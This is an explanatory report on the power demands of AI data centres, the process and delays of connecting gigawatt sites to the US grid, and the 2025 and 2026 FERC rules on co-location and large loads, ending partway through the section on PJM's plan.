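# Powering frontier AI: grid connections, gigawatt data-centre sites, and the Gulf and Indian projects

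## What a gigawatt AI data centre is and how much power AI uses

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. In an AI data centre, most of those computers have chips made for AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. The chips are used for training, a long calculation in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users. Both take a lot of electricity. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW). A large AI site can exceed 100 MW, using as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest site under construction could use as much as 2 million households do. Companies now plan single sites of 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, and above, and getting power to such a site often takes longer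 than constructing the building.

### Power, energy and computing capacity

Watts measure power, the rate at which a machine uses electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Grid companies have to build for the highest power a site may draw, while national statistics mostly measure energy, so the same data centre can look very large in grid figures and modest in national ones.

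A figure in gigawatts can also refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is what the chips, servers and network equipment draw. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 20% more power than its computing equipment alone. For example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, records plans for an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, with 2.2 GW of power supply and 1.8 GW of IT capacity, and either figure could accurately be given as the site's size.

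Neither number measures how much computing the site can do, because newer chips do more work per watt. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the performance of one NVIDIA H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's table, each chip of NVIDIA's later GB200 generation counts as about 2.5 H100s.

### Why the chips sit so close together, and where the power goes

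A traditional data centre runs millions of separate applications for many customers. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company's newest AI sites run one complex job across all their hardware. The chips constantly exchange results and have to wait for them to arrive. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) names the speed of light as a key bottleneck, because every extra metre of cable adds delay. Engineers therefore pack the chips as tightly as they can into racks, which are cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Microsoft designs for about 140 kilowatts (kW) a rack and 1,360 kW a row, and cools the racks with liquid, which carries away far more heat than air does.

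According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027, when one rack could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households.

Owners also want to run the chips hard. Electricity costs little compared with the hardware (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so an idle chip mainly wastes the money spent on it. "Near full load" is a fair description of training. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training servers run at 80% of their maximum on average over a year. It assumes only 20% for inference by 2030, because operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hour and many of them are idle at night. Both figures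 are based on conversations with industry experts, and according to the report, there are no published data to check the inference figure. This uncertainty will matter more over time, because the report also projects that training will fall from about 35% of AI server power in 2024 to roughly 20% in 2030.

The load of a busy site also fluctuates, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause together to communicate. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half a site's rated server load within a second. Operators are adding batteries to absorb these swings, and NVIDIA now builds energy storage into the power supplies of its newest racks.

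Less than half of an AI data centre's electricity reaches its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the AI calculations. Epoch AI estimates the overheads from three ratios, mostly based on NVIDIA's specifications for GB200 systems. The whole server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs. All the IT equipment, including the switches between servers, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility at its peak draws 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. The facility therefore draws 2.44 times as much as its GPUs, which account for about 41% of the total. The rest of the server takes about 22%, other IT equipment takes about 9%, and cooling and losses take most of the remainder.

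### From chips to a year's electricity

Take a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with 72 to a rack and 140 kW to each rack.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of racks | 100,000 ÷ 72 | 1,389 |
| IT power | 1,389 × 140 kW | 194 MW |
| Peak facility power | 194 MW × 1.4 | 272 MW |
| Electricity in a year at full load | 194 MW × 1.145 × 8,760 hours | 1.95 TWh |

The table uses two PUE values for different purposes. Epoch AI's 1.4 applies at peak load, which determines how large a grid connection the site needs. Smith and colleagues put the annual average for American AI facilities at 1.145, which is the better multiplier for annual energy. The gap is wide enough that differences in method probably explain part of it. Epoch AI averaged two industry estimates, whereas Smith and colleagues simulated cooling systems. With a PUE of 1.4 all year, the cluster would use 2.38 TWh.

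The figure of 140 kW per rack is reasonably close to the manufacturers' numbers. NVIDIA gives approximately 120 kW for its GB200 rack, and Supermicro, which builds servers around NVIDIA's chips, gives 125 to 135 kW. For the newer GB300 rack, Lenovo lists 136 kW, made up of 118 kW of liquid-cooled equipment and 18 kW of air-cooled equipment. So 140 kW is slightly more than the newer racks need, and a cluster of GB200 racks at NVIDIA's figure would need 167 MW instead of 194 MW.

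A larger correction goes the other way, because the racks are not all of the IT equipment. Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for the switches and management computers outside them raises IT power to 222 MW and peak facility power to 310 MW. That is 3.1 kW per GPU, or about 320,000 GPUs to a gigawatt. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with forecasts by Epoch AI, gives a similar figure for the Abilene project: 1.2 GW for 400,000 GPUs of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation (to which the GB200 belongs), or 3 kW each. The 2.2 GW plan above is for a later and larger phase of the same site. The older Colossus cluster in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed about 150 MW for its first 100,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW each. A GB200 therefore takes about twice the power of an H100, including all overheads, for about two and a half times the computing.

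These figures assume full load. Smith and colleagues estimate that an idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. If a working server draws all of its rated power, a cluster at 80% utilisation averages 84% of its maximum power and uses 1.64 TWh a year. At 20% utilisation, the same cluster averages 36% and uses 0.70 TWh, less than half as much.

### How much power AI uses now

In 2019 the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was the 13 MW Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By 2025 Colossus had reached 280 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record IT power of a single AI site doubled every ten months from mid-2024 to September 2026.

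Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capacity was about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). Epoch multiplied the number of chips sold by the five largest makers by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else a data centre needs. The result is an upper figure for actual draw because it assumes that all the chips are in working data centres and running at full power at the same time. Some were surely still in warehouses or unfinished halls. Ostrovsky's July 2026 update gives the worldwide total only as "tens of gigawatts" and puts AI at a few percent of American electricity use.

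The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. Their use grew by 17% that year, and use at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, with use at AI-focused sites tripling from 2025. AI-focused sites would by then use about as much as all other data centres combined, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. Half of 950 TWh, divided by three, gives a rough estimate of 160 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2025, an average draw of 18 GW. This is broadly consistent with 30 GW of capacity at the end of that year, since capacity grew quickly during the year and chips seldom run at their maximum.

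### Forecasts to 2030

The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh would be around 3% of world electricity demand. This is cautious by current standards. The agency sees projects multiplying, but it thinks shortages of grid connections, equipment and chips make scenarios with faster near-term growth less likely.

Smith and colleagues expect much more, forecasting 649 TWh for the United States alone in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843, up from 192 TWh in 2024. That would be 11.8% of the country's electricity and two thirds of the IEA's total for the whole world, so the two forecasts can hardly both be right. The laboratory's model starts from expected chip shipments and calculates how much electricity the chips would use once installed. It ignores any change in the availability of grid power, and it assigns every custom AI chip in the worldwide forecast to the United States, although Google, for one, runs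 some of its own abroad. Both choices raise the American figure, or at least do not lower it. The forecast is best read as the electricity the expected chips would use if enough power were available, which it may not be.

EPRI and Epoch AI estimated power demand rather than energy use, both for individual training runs and in total. In August 2025 the largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW each. They project that the largest runs will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030, measured as the peak demand of the whole facility. The projection combines three trends. The computing used to train the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Hardware efficiency should improve by 33 to 52% a year, which reduces the power needed for a given amount of computing. Training runs should lengthen by 10 to 20% a year, which lowers peak demand by spreading the work over more days. Dividing 4.2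 by the two offsetting trends gives power growth of 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. This is somewhat faster than the historical 2.2-fold because runs already last more than 100 days and companies are reluctant to wait much longer for a model.

Training runs would still reach the forecast 4 GW if growth in computing slowed noticeably, because power only has to roughly double each year to get there from 100 or 150 MW in five years. A more serious doubt is whether developers will keep paying, since a cluster of that size could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A 4 GW run would not necessarily need a single 4 GW site, because developers have already synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart.

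The same paper gives a figure of 5 GW for all American AI data centres in August 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. The 5 GW figure looks low next to Epoch AI's later count of 30 GW worldwide, a large share of it in the United States, even allowing for chips not yet switched on. Writing eleven months after that paper, Ostrovsky extrapolates that American AI demand will reach 100 GW in 2030 if the trend continues. This is about double the paper's figure for 2030, which suggests that these numbers are quite uncertain.

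Some published forecasts need their arithmetic checked before use. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites data that over 80 GW of American data-centre capacity could come online by 2030 and use over 800 TWh a year. But drawing 80 GW continuously for a year uses only 701 TWh. The two figures are consistent only if the 80 GW covers IT equipment alone, with cooling additional, and every site runs at full power all year, which data centres do not do.

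### What an announced gigawatt contains

A developer finds the land, arranges the power and builds the data centre. A chip owner, often a cloud company, fills it with computers, and an AI company trains and runs its models on them. The utility delivers the electricity and bills for it, the grid operator runs the region's transmission grid and often its power market, and the regulator sets the rules and approves the prices. One company may have several of these roles, or the computing may pass through more than one company before it reaches the AI company. According to Epoch AI's table, Oracle, a cloud company, owns the cluster at Abilene, and its computing passes through Microsoft to OpenAI.

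When such a group announces "1 GW", the number usually describes the finished site, and the project has five stages to go through.

- Announced: the companies have published a plan. They may not yet have the land, the money or any promise of power.
- Permitted: the authorities have allowed construction, which does not oblige anyone to supply electricity.
- Under construction: crews are at work, often on a first phase of a few hundred megawatts.
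- Energised: the site receives power through its permanent connection. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, note cases where the building stood ready and the grid could not yet connect it.
- Filled with chips: the owner has installed the computers and put them to work.

Some announced projects are much less certain than others. Epoch AI's table includes a 5 GW Meta campus that is based on rumour and that Epoch AI itself marks as unlikely. Even a site with a live grid connection may draw far less than its nominal power, because operators fill the halls gradually and, according to the IEA, often ask for a larger connection than they need at first. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres use only around 50% of their connection capacity on average, owing to spare equipment and maintenance. At that rate, a 1 GW connection carries about 4.4 TWh a year, half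 of what it would carry at full use. Their 2030 figure of 649 TWh, an average draw of 74 GW, therefore corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections.

Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI and its partners, shows the gap between planned and operating capacity. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate's American sites would have more than 9 GW of capacity by 2029. At the time, 0.3 GW was in operation, all of it at Abilene, and six other sites were under active construction.

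## How a large site gets a grid connection, and why it takes years

An announced gigawatt site can operate only after interconnection, which is the process of studies, contracts and construction that joins a customer to the grid. Transmission lines carry electricity over long distances at high voltage, often 230 kilovolts (kV) or more, and substations lower the voltage for local use. A shop or an office connects to the wires in the street, but a site of 100 MW or more usually needs its own substation on the transmission system. The utility may also have to strengthen lines many miles away to carry the extra power.

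American utilities have no common procedure for connecting large customers to the grid. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* that most utilities had evaluated these customers case by case, whereas power plants go through a fairly standard process. The main steps are still similar in most places, and public records in Virginia show most of these steps for one request. The request is for Centreport, the connection point for a new data centre in Stafford County, south of Washington. The utility is Dominion Energy, which also serves northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market.

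### From application to energisation

A developer first asks a utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. At Centreport, the customer wanted more than 100 MW. Dominion's distribution business then asked the company's transmission business for service from 1 July 2027, according to Dominion Energy's *Dominion Local Plan* (2025). The process is similar in most of Texas, where the developer files with a local utility, which forwards requests for sites of 75 MW or more to ERCOT, the grid operator.

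Filing the request takes weeks at most, but the utility can send it back if the developer has no right to the land or has not paid the fee. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, directs the state's regulator to require developers to prove they control the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Song and colleagues put construction costs in Dallas at $10 million to $11 million per megawatt, so the minimum fee is about 0.001% of the cost of a 1 GW campus.

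The utility's planners then run a load study, adding the new site to a computer model of the grid and looking for equipment that it would overload. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for part of the central United States, aims to finish this study within 90 days. Elsewhere, a request may wait much longer for its study to begin. Planners return a request if its technical data are missing or wrong, and they may have to repeat the study when another project drops out.

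A facilities study follows and usually takes some months more. Engineers work out what the utility has to build, what it will cost and when it could be ready. A customer who changes the project's size or date at this stage may have to go back to the load study. At Centreport, the two nearest substations lacked the capacity for the customer's full load, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) on the project. Dominion therefore chose to cut into an existing line and build a new 230 kV switching station there.

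Next, the developer signs a contract, posts financial security and agrees to pay for some or all of the new equipment. In July 2026, Virginia's regulators told Dominion to draw up a policy that charges large customers directly for substations and lines built only for them (TechInformed, *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*). Many requests end around the contract stage, because speculative applicants often withdraw after seeing the study results. Even a signed contract does not guarantee a connection date. Dominion had more than 48 GW of data-centre load under contract in December 2025 (Oladimeji, 2026, *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity*). Two months later, only about 25 GW of the requests it held had a projected connection date (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*).

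In Virginia, the State Corporation Commission also had to approve the new station, Centreport, which it did on 10 June 2025. The timing is clearer for Tributary, a similar station that will supply a technology park in Spotsylvania County. According to the commission's *Final Order* (2025) on Tributary, Dominion received the request in November 2023, and the commission approved the station at the end of June 2025. Study, design and approval took 19 months, with construction still to come.

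If the load study found overloaded lines, the utility has to rebuild them or add new ones. These network upgrades are usually the longest step. Dominion Energy (2025) is rebuilding most of a transmission corridor that runs through Stafford County, between Fredericksburg and Possum Point, to make two 230 kV lines available. The rebuild takes three to four years. The company's distribution business has asked for thirteen new data-centre substations along that corridor alone. Permits, landowner objections and late transformer deliveries can extend the work.

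The utility builds the substation, often at the same time as the upgrades, and tests the connection with the customer. Song and colleagues note that unexpected problems in these tests can cause further delay. Once the connection is energised, the site receives only part of its power at first. Dominion expected Centreport to draw 4 MW in its first summer and 136 MW in the summer of 2029, about five years after the company entered the request in its planning records.

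### What a load study tests

The central test is whether every line and transformer stays within its limits if one element of the grid fails when demand is highest. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, because a grid of N elements has to work with any one of them missing.

Suppose that two lines supply an area with a peak demand of 350 MW, and that each line can safely carry 500 MW. The area has 150 MW of spare capacity, rather than 650 MW, because each line must be able to carry everything if the other fails. A 200 MW data centre would raise peak demand to 550 MW. Each line would carry 275 MW in normal operation, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 550 MW. The data centre would therefore fail the test, and the utility would have to raise the capacity of the lines or build a third one. Real grids have thousands of elements, and the software repeats the calculation for each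 failure that could matter.

Utilities cannot waive this test to connect a customer sooner, because the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards. Dominion cited those standards in both Virginia cases.

Planners also study what happens in the seconds after a disturbance. In Virginia, brief power-quality problems have caused data centres to switch to their backup systems, leaving the grid with more generation than demand. The developer therefore has to supply a dynamic model, a mathematical description of how the site's equipment reacts to such events. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a briefing by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate, reports that 47 projects totalling 20 GW missed the current round of studies because their developers had not submitted a dynamic model by 10 July 2026.

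The assumptions in these studies are cautious. Song and colleagues explain that grid operators generally calculate available capacity by subtracting what they have already allocated from the thermal limit of the lines and substations, then compare the result with the new customer's maximum draw at the annual peak. CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs* criticizes this approach, particularly in Texas, where planners assume that a campus's batteries will be charging just when its computers are drawing the most power. The caution is reasonable because the grid operator cannot rely on a battery that the owner is free to use differently. But a line can then be fully allocated and still have room in most hours of the year, so some utilities now offer earlier, non-firm connections to customers who accept occasional power cuts.

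Each study also depends on the capacity allocated to other projects. Planners assume that projects ahead in the queue will connect, so if one withdraws, the set of overloaded lines can change and planners may have to recalculate. This was manageable when there were few requests, but ERCOT had built its process for 40 to 50 projects when 225 new requests arrived, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. ERCOT has since switched from studying projects individually to studying them in batches, a change Billo (2026) presented to its board in February 2026 in *ERCOT Large Load Batch Study Update*.

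### The customers' queue and the power plants' queue

Grid operators keep separate queues for customers that would draw power and power plants that would supply it. Press reports often confuse the two, and similar totals make this easy to do in Texas. In June 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had about 474 GW of requests from large customers and 463 GW from power plants. Data centres made up about 90% of the customer total, while solar farms and batteries made up 72% of the power-plant total.

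S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines* (2026) counts 1,740 GW of power plants and storage in interconnection queues nationwide in June 2026. Just over 22% of that capacity had an approved interconnection agreement. A comparable national total for customers would be hard to compile, because many utilities have no formal queue for them and publish little about pending requests.

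Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) reports that power plants in the areas where data centres are growing fastest have been waiting three to four years to connect. It covers the queues of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, and PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. Gas plants get through much faster than solar farms and batteries. Carbon Direct counts about 1,500 projects in the two queues, totalling more than 300 GW. It evidently defines the queue more narrowly than ERCOT, which lists 1,949 power-plant requests in Texas alone.

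The best-known wait for customers is in northern Virginia, where Dominion said in 2024 that new connections could take up to seven years. Axios (2024) reported that this was the usual three to four years plus a new delay of one to three years. The longer wait applied only to sites above 100 MW that Dominion had not yet evaluated, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Power Hookups in Virginia* (2024).

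The wait may have grown since then. According to News From The States' *New state law mandates review of Dominion's load forecasting* (2026), Dominion now handles about ten requests at a time, each capped at 300 MW, and an industry group told regulators that the queue could take up to 15 years to work through. The group opposes Dominion's process and has an interest in a high number, but its estimate is conceivable. In February 2026 Dominion held about 45 GW of requests without a connection date. At 3 GW or less per batch, these would fill at least 15 batches, which would take at least 15 years if each batch took a year. Dominion also receives about ten new requests a month, totalling 2 to 3 GW, which is nearly a full batch.

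*Project Stalled*, an opinion article in Data Center Frontier, puts some large customers' waits for a grid connection in PJM at more than eight years. It cites no source, and the figure may instead refer to power plants waiting to connect.

Delays in connecting power plants can also hold up customers. If a data centre brings its own plant, and that plant has to clear its connection queue before the grid operator will connect the data centre, the two waits run one after the other, which CSIS calls "sequential drag". Customers without their own plant can be delayed too, because a utility cannot safely promise another gigawatt at peak demand unless the region has enough generation. If the utility is counting on a new plant that is still waiting for a connection, the customer also has to wait or accept less power at first.

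Texas added about 23 GW of generation in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Clean Power Press (2026), but ERCOT's preliminary forecast of April 2026 shows large customers adding more than 250 GW of demand by 2032. The 463 GW of plants in the queue may not meet that demand, because many of them will never operate and solar farms produce nothing at night, when data centres still need power.

### Speculative requests and the Texas queue

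Requests to connect large loads to the ERCOT grid in Texas rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025 and about 474 GW in June 2026. The grid's record demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023, according to ERCOT (2026).

The two earlier numbers come from Clean Power Press, a weaker source than ERCOT. In June 2026 it gave 226 GW as the current total, when ERCOT was already counting more than 438 GW. But demand has clearly risen. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that demand under study rose from just under 72 GW to more than 200 GW in the eleven months to October 2025, and that 80 of the projects exceeded 1 GW. Clean Power Press also reports 198 GW of new applications in the first quarter of 2026. Adding these to the 226 GW gives 424 GW, which is consistent with ERCOT's later totals.

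No one expects all of this to be real demand. Powell and colleagues explain why a sensible developer files more requests than it needs. A data centre can serve its users from almost anywhere with a good internet connection, and the developer cannot know which utility will be quickest, so it applies to several and builds where it can get power first. A company that applies in five places for one 500 MW site adds 2,500 MW to the queues. Some developers also apply just to find out what a connection would cost, because utilities publish so little about spare capacity. Utilities have also traditionally handled requests first come, first served, which encourages developers to file early, before they have land or a tenant.

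Delay costs far more than a few extra application fees, which strengthens the incentive to file extra applications. *Project Stalled* cites an estimate that a six-month delay to a 60 MW AI data centre would cut the annual return on the investment from 17.1% to 8.8%.

An April 2026 breakdown in Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* shows that most of the projects were at an early stage. Of 445.8 GW, 321 GW had no studies submitted to ERCOT, and 93.7 GW was under review. Another 22 GW had met the planning requirements, 3.2 GW had approval to energise but was not yet operating, and 5.9 GW was in operation. By late July, when ERCOT was screening projects for its first batch study, the total had reached 498 GW. About 205 GW was eligible, and 274 GW had no qualifying study. Very large requests were not all at an early stage. Projects without a qualifying study averaged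 870 MW each, while one group of 127 eligible projects averaged about 900 MW.

Powell and colleagues cite analysts who think there may be as many as ten requests for every data centre completed. At that rate, developers would build about 47 GW of the capacity requested in Texas. This is a rough guide at best, because the ratio is at the high end of the estimates and is based on the number of projects, regardless of size. It is also a national figure, and a company may drop a Texas request because it has built the same data centre in Ohio.

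Other ways of estimating the share give very different answers. Only 1.3% of the April total was in operation, but most of the requests were less than a year old, so that figure is a poor guide to how many will succeed. ERCOT's preliminary forecast of more than 250 GW by 2032 implies that over half will. The research firm Enverus expected 21.7 GW to enter the first batch study, about a tenth of what ERCOT found eligible. Part of the difference arises because Enverus looked at 197 projects, while ERCOT's list had 688.

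The forecast of 250 GW is the hardest to believe. Ostrovsky extrapolated that AI demand in the entire United States would be 100 GW in 2030, and even a tenth of the Texas requests would be nearly half of that. A tenth therefore seems a reasonable central guess, though the true share could easily be half or double that. Utilities also disagree about how much of the requested capacity to count. In an EPRI survey of 24 utilities, ten included data centres' full requested capacity in their demand forecasts, eight reduced it by some factor and six left it out.

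Speculative requests also slow down serious ones. Planners study sites that no one will build, reserve capacity for them, and then redo the calculations when the developers withdraw. Google complained to Virginia's regulators that Dominion had no strong way to remove duplicate requests, and that this distorted the utility's forecasts and would probably raise costs for all its customers.

### Does the grid always take longer than the building?

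According to IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), a new data centre takes one to three years, while new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete. This gap is the usual explanation for the bottleneck, and it is broadly right for a site that needs a new transmission line. But 15 years looks high for advanced economies, where the IEA's 2025 figure for new lines was four to eight years, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI*. The 5-to-15-year range also appeared in an earlier IEA release about grids in general, *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*, so it is not a recent measurement of the AI boom.

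More importantly, the comparison assumes that the site needs new grid infrastructure. If the grid has hosting capacity (room for a new customer without an upgrade), the work may amount to a substation and a short line. Powell and colleagues quote a developer who, only a few years ago, could get power almost anywhere in the United States within a year. Even now, Song and colleagues list total lead times of 2.5 years in Dallas and 2 years in Mumbai, compared with 7 in Virginia and 10 in Amsterdam and Tokyo. They estimate that building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months, so in Dallas and Mumbai the grid connection may take no longer than construction.

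Between an easy connection and a new line, the utility can often get more out of the lines it has. The IEA gives these typical figures:

| Work on the grid | Added capacity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating (adjusting a line's limit to the weather) | 20–30% | 1–2 years |
| Reconductoring (putting better wires on an existing line) | 50–100% | 3–4 years |
| Voltage uprating (running an existing line at a higher voltage) | 100–200% | 4–7 years |
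| New high-voltage line | Depends on the line | 7 years or more |

The quickest option, letting a line carry more power when the weather is cool or windy, is the least useful for a customer who needs power at all times, because demand in Texas peaks in August, when it is hot. Reconductoring, which replaces the line's wires, adds capacity in any weather. If a developer starts building a year or two after applying, the reconductoring and the site might be finished at the same time.

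Spare grid capacity soon runs out in a popular area. The first data centre to use it may connect quickly, but the next one triggers an upgrade. In Loudoun County, the centre of the northern Virginia market, Dominion once had to pause new connections. Data Center Frontier's *Dominion Resumes New Connections, But Loudoun Faces Lengthy Power Constraints* reported that the utility resumed them by giving customers part of the power they had requested while it worked on the grid. A large site can therefore open on time with some of its computers running, even if the full supply is years away.

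The IEA's contrast holds more often for a gigawatt site than for a data centre of 50 or 100 MW, because few points on any grid have a gigawatt to spare at peak demand with one line out of service. Splitting the project into smaller requests does not avoid the problem, because they would draw on the same lines. Under Dominion's 300 MW cap, a 1 GW campus would need at least four places in the queue.

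## New rules for connecting large loads

Several authorities in the United States share control over how data centres connect to the grid, and most have been rewriting their rules since late 2025. They are trying to connect serious projects sooner without causing blackouts or making households cover the cost.

### Who has authority over what

The Federal Power Act, the main federal electricity law, leaves states to regulate retail sales, in which a utility sells electricity to the customer who uses it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which power companies sell to each other. The law firm Day Pitney notes that FERC reaffirmed this division in its December 2025 order on data centres. States also decide where power plants may be built and what mix of plants they want, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located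 Loads in PJM* explains.

A large data centre usually falls under both systems. In Virginia, it buys electricity from Dominion at prices that the state commission approves. Dominion gets transmission service for that customer from PJM under a tariff (the published prices and conditions for a service) that FERC approves.

It is unclear who regulates the physical connection between a retail customer and a transmission line. The Energy Department argued in October 2025 that such connections fall "squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction. FERC decided its December case without settling the question, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*. FERC's later orders mostly concern the transmission service that an "eligible customer", typically the utility, takes on a data centre's behalf. This approach is legally safer for FERC, but it means a federal rule may bind the utility without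 directly binding the data centre.

### The Energy Department's request and the co-location order

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider a national rule that would give large loads standard connection procedures and contracts. Grid operators would also study a data centre together with any power plant sharing its connection point. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) summarises the reasoning, which is that a plant and a large customer placed close together may need fewer grid upgrades than either would alone.

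FERC first acted in a narrower case, opened in February 2025, about co-location in PJM. In co-location, a data centre connects to a power plant on the plant's side of its grid connection. Developers liked this because it seemed likely to avoid PJM's long delays, but PJM had no clear rules for it. On 18 December 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable and ordered PJM to offer three new transmission services alongside the existing one.

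| Service | What the co-located data centre can draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Network service (existing) | Its full demand, on a firm basis, once the necessary upgrades are complete |
| Interim non-firm service | Whatever power is available while it waits for those upgrades |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts at all times, and no more |
| Non-firm contract demand | A contracted amount that the grid may curtail |

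Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000 MW data centre beside a 900 MW power plant. With firm contract demand, the data centre could buy 100 MW from the grid and take the rest from the plant. PJM would then plan transmission and generation for only 100 MW. If the plant failed, the data centre could not take another 900 MW from the grid. It would need automatic equipment to keep its draw within 100 MW, and would have to use backup power or shut down most of its computers.

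The interim service may matter more to a developer in a hurry. Foley & Lardner explain that a large data centre on full network service would probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade. Under the interim service, it can start earlier if it accepts interruptions. The upgrades still take just as long, and a site that cannot tolerate interruptions gains little.

FERC also requires every co-located data centre to help pay for regulation, which keeps supply and demand balanced from moment to moment, and for black start, which restores the grid after a blackout. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* says this applies even when the data centre is drawing nothing from the grid. If an existing plant stops serving the grid to supply a data centre, the plant's owner must pay for any network upgrades PJM then needs, according to Jones Day's *FERC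 Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). Those upgrades do not replace the plant's output, so co-location with an existing plant can still leave the region short of power.

In April 2026, FERC accepted several of PJM's changes for new plants that serve co-located data centres. Probably the most useful change lets a developer ask to send less power to the grid than the plant can produce. PJM then studies only the requested amount, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*. A 1,000 MW plant that plans to export 200 MW could therefore avoid upgrades designed for the full 1,000 MW.

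FERC largely upheld the December order on 18 June 2026. It also opened the new services to customers with their own generation behind the meter (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). PJM still had to revise parts of its tariff, so the services were still being worked out well after the December order.

### The six orders of June 2026

On the same day, FERC issued show-cause orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. Each order requires the operator either to defend its existing tariff or to explain how it would fix it. The orders do not cover utilities outside these regions, which serve much of the Southeast and the West.

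FERC proposed to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV. The definition excludes co-located data centres, because FERC was already dealing with them in the PJM case. The 50 MW threshold is low compared with current projects, so almost any large AI site that takes its power from the transmission grid would qualify.

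The order to PJM identified four gaps in its tariff:

- PJM lacked application, study and operating rules for transmission service to large loads.
- It needed to make upgrade costs more transparent and to have a standard cost recovery agreement, so that other customers would not end up paying.
- It offered no suitable service to large loads that were willing to limit their use of the grid.
- It lacked clear terms for power plants serving a co-located or nearby large load. "Nearby" could mean no more than two substations away.

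PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to respond. FERC separately gave PJM 30 days to report how it would secure enough generation, because PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. FERC said that the reforms should apply to future connections and disrupt existing contracts as little as possible. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

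PJM already had a serious generation problem. It holds auctions in advance to buy capacity, which is a commitment from power plants and other resources to be available when needed. The auction for 2027/28 fell about 6,600 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement, and the one for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026) describes a faster connection process that FERC had approved for up to ten large power-plant projects a year, but developers still have to build the plants.

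### Why FERC rejected most of PJM's plan

In July 2026, PJM's board announced measures that included a registry of large loads, a "bring your own capacity" rule and an interim service for large loads without matching new generation. Customers using the interim service could connect if they agreed to curtailment in the lead-up to a grid emergency. According to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, big new users would have had to line up extra power or risk being the first to lose supply.

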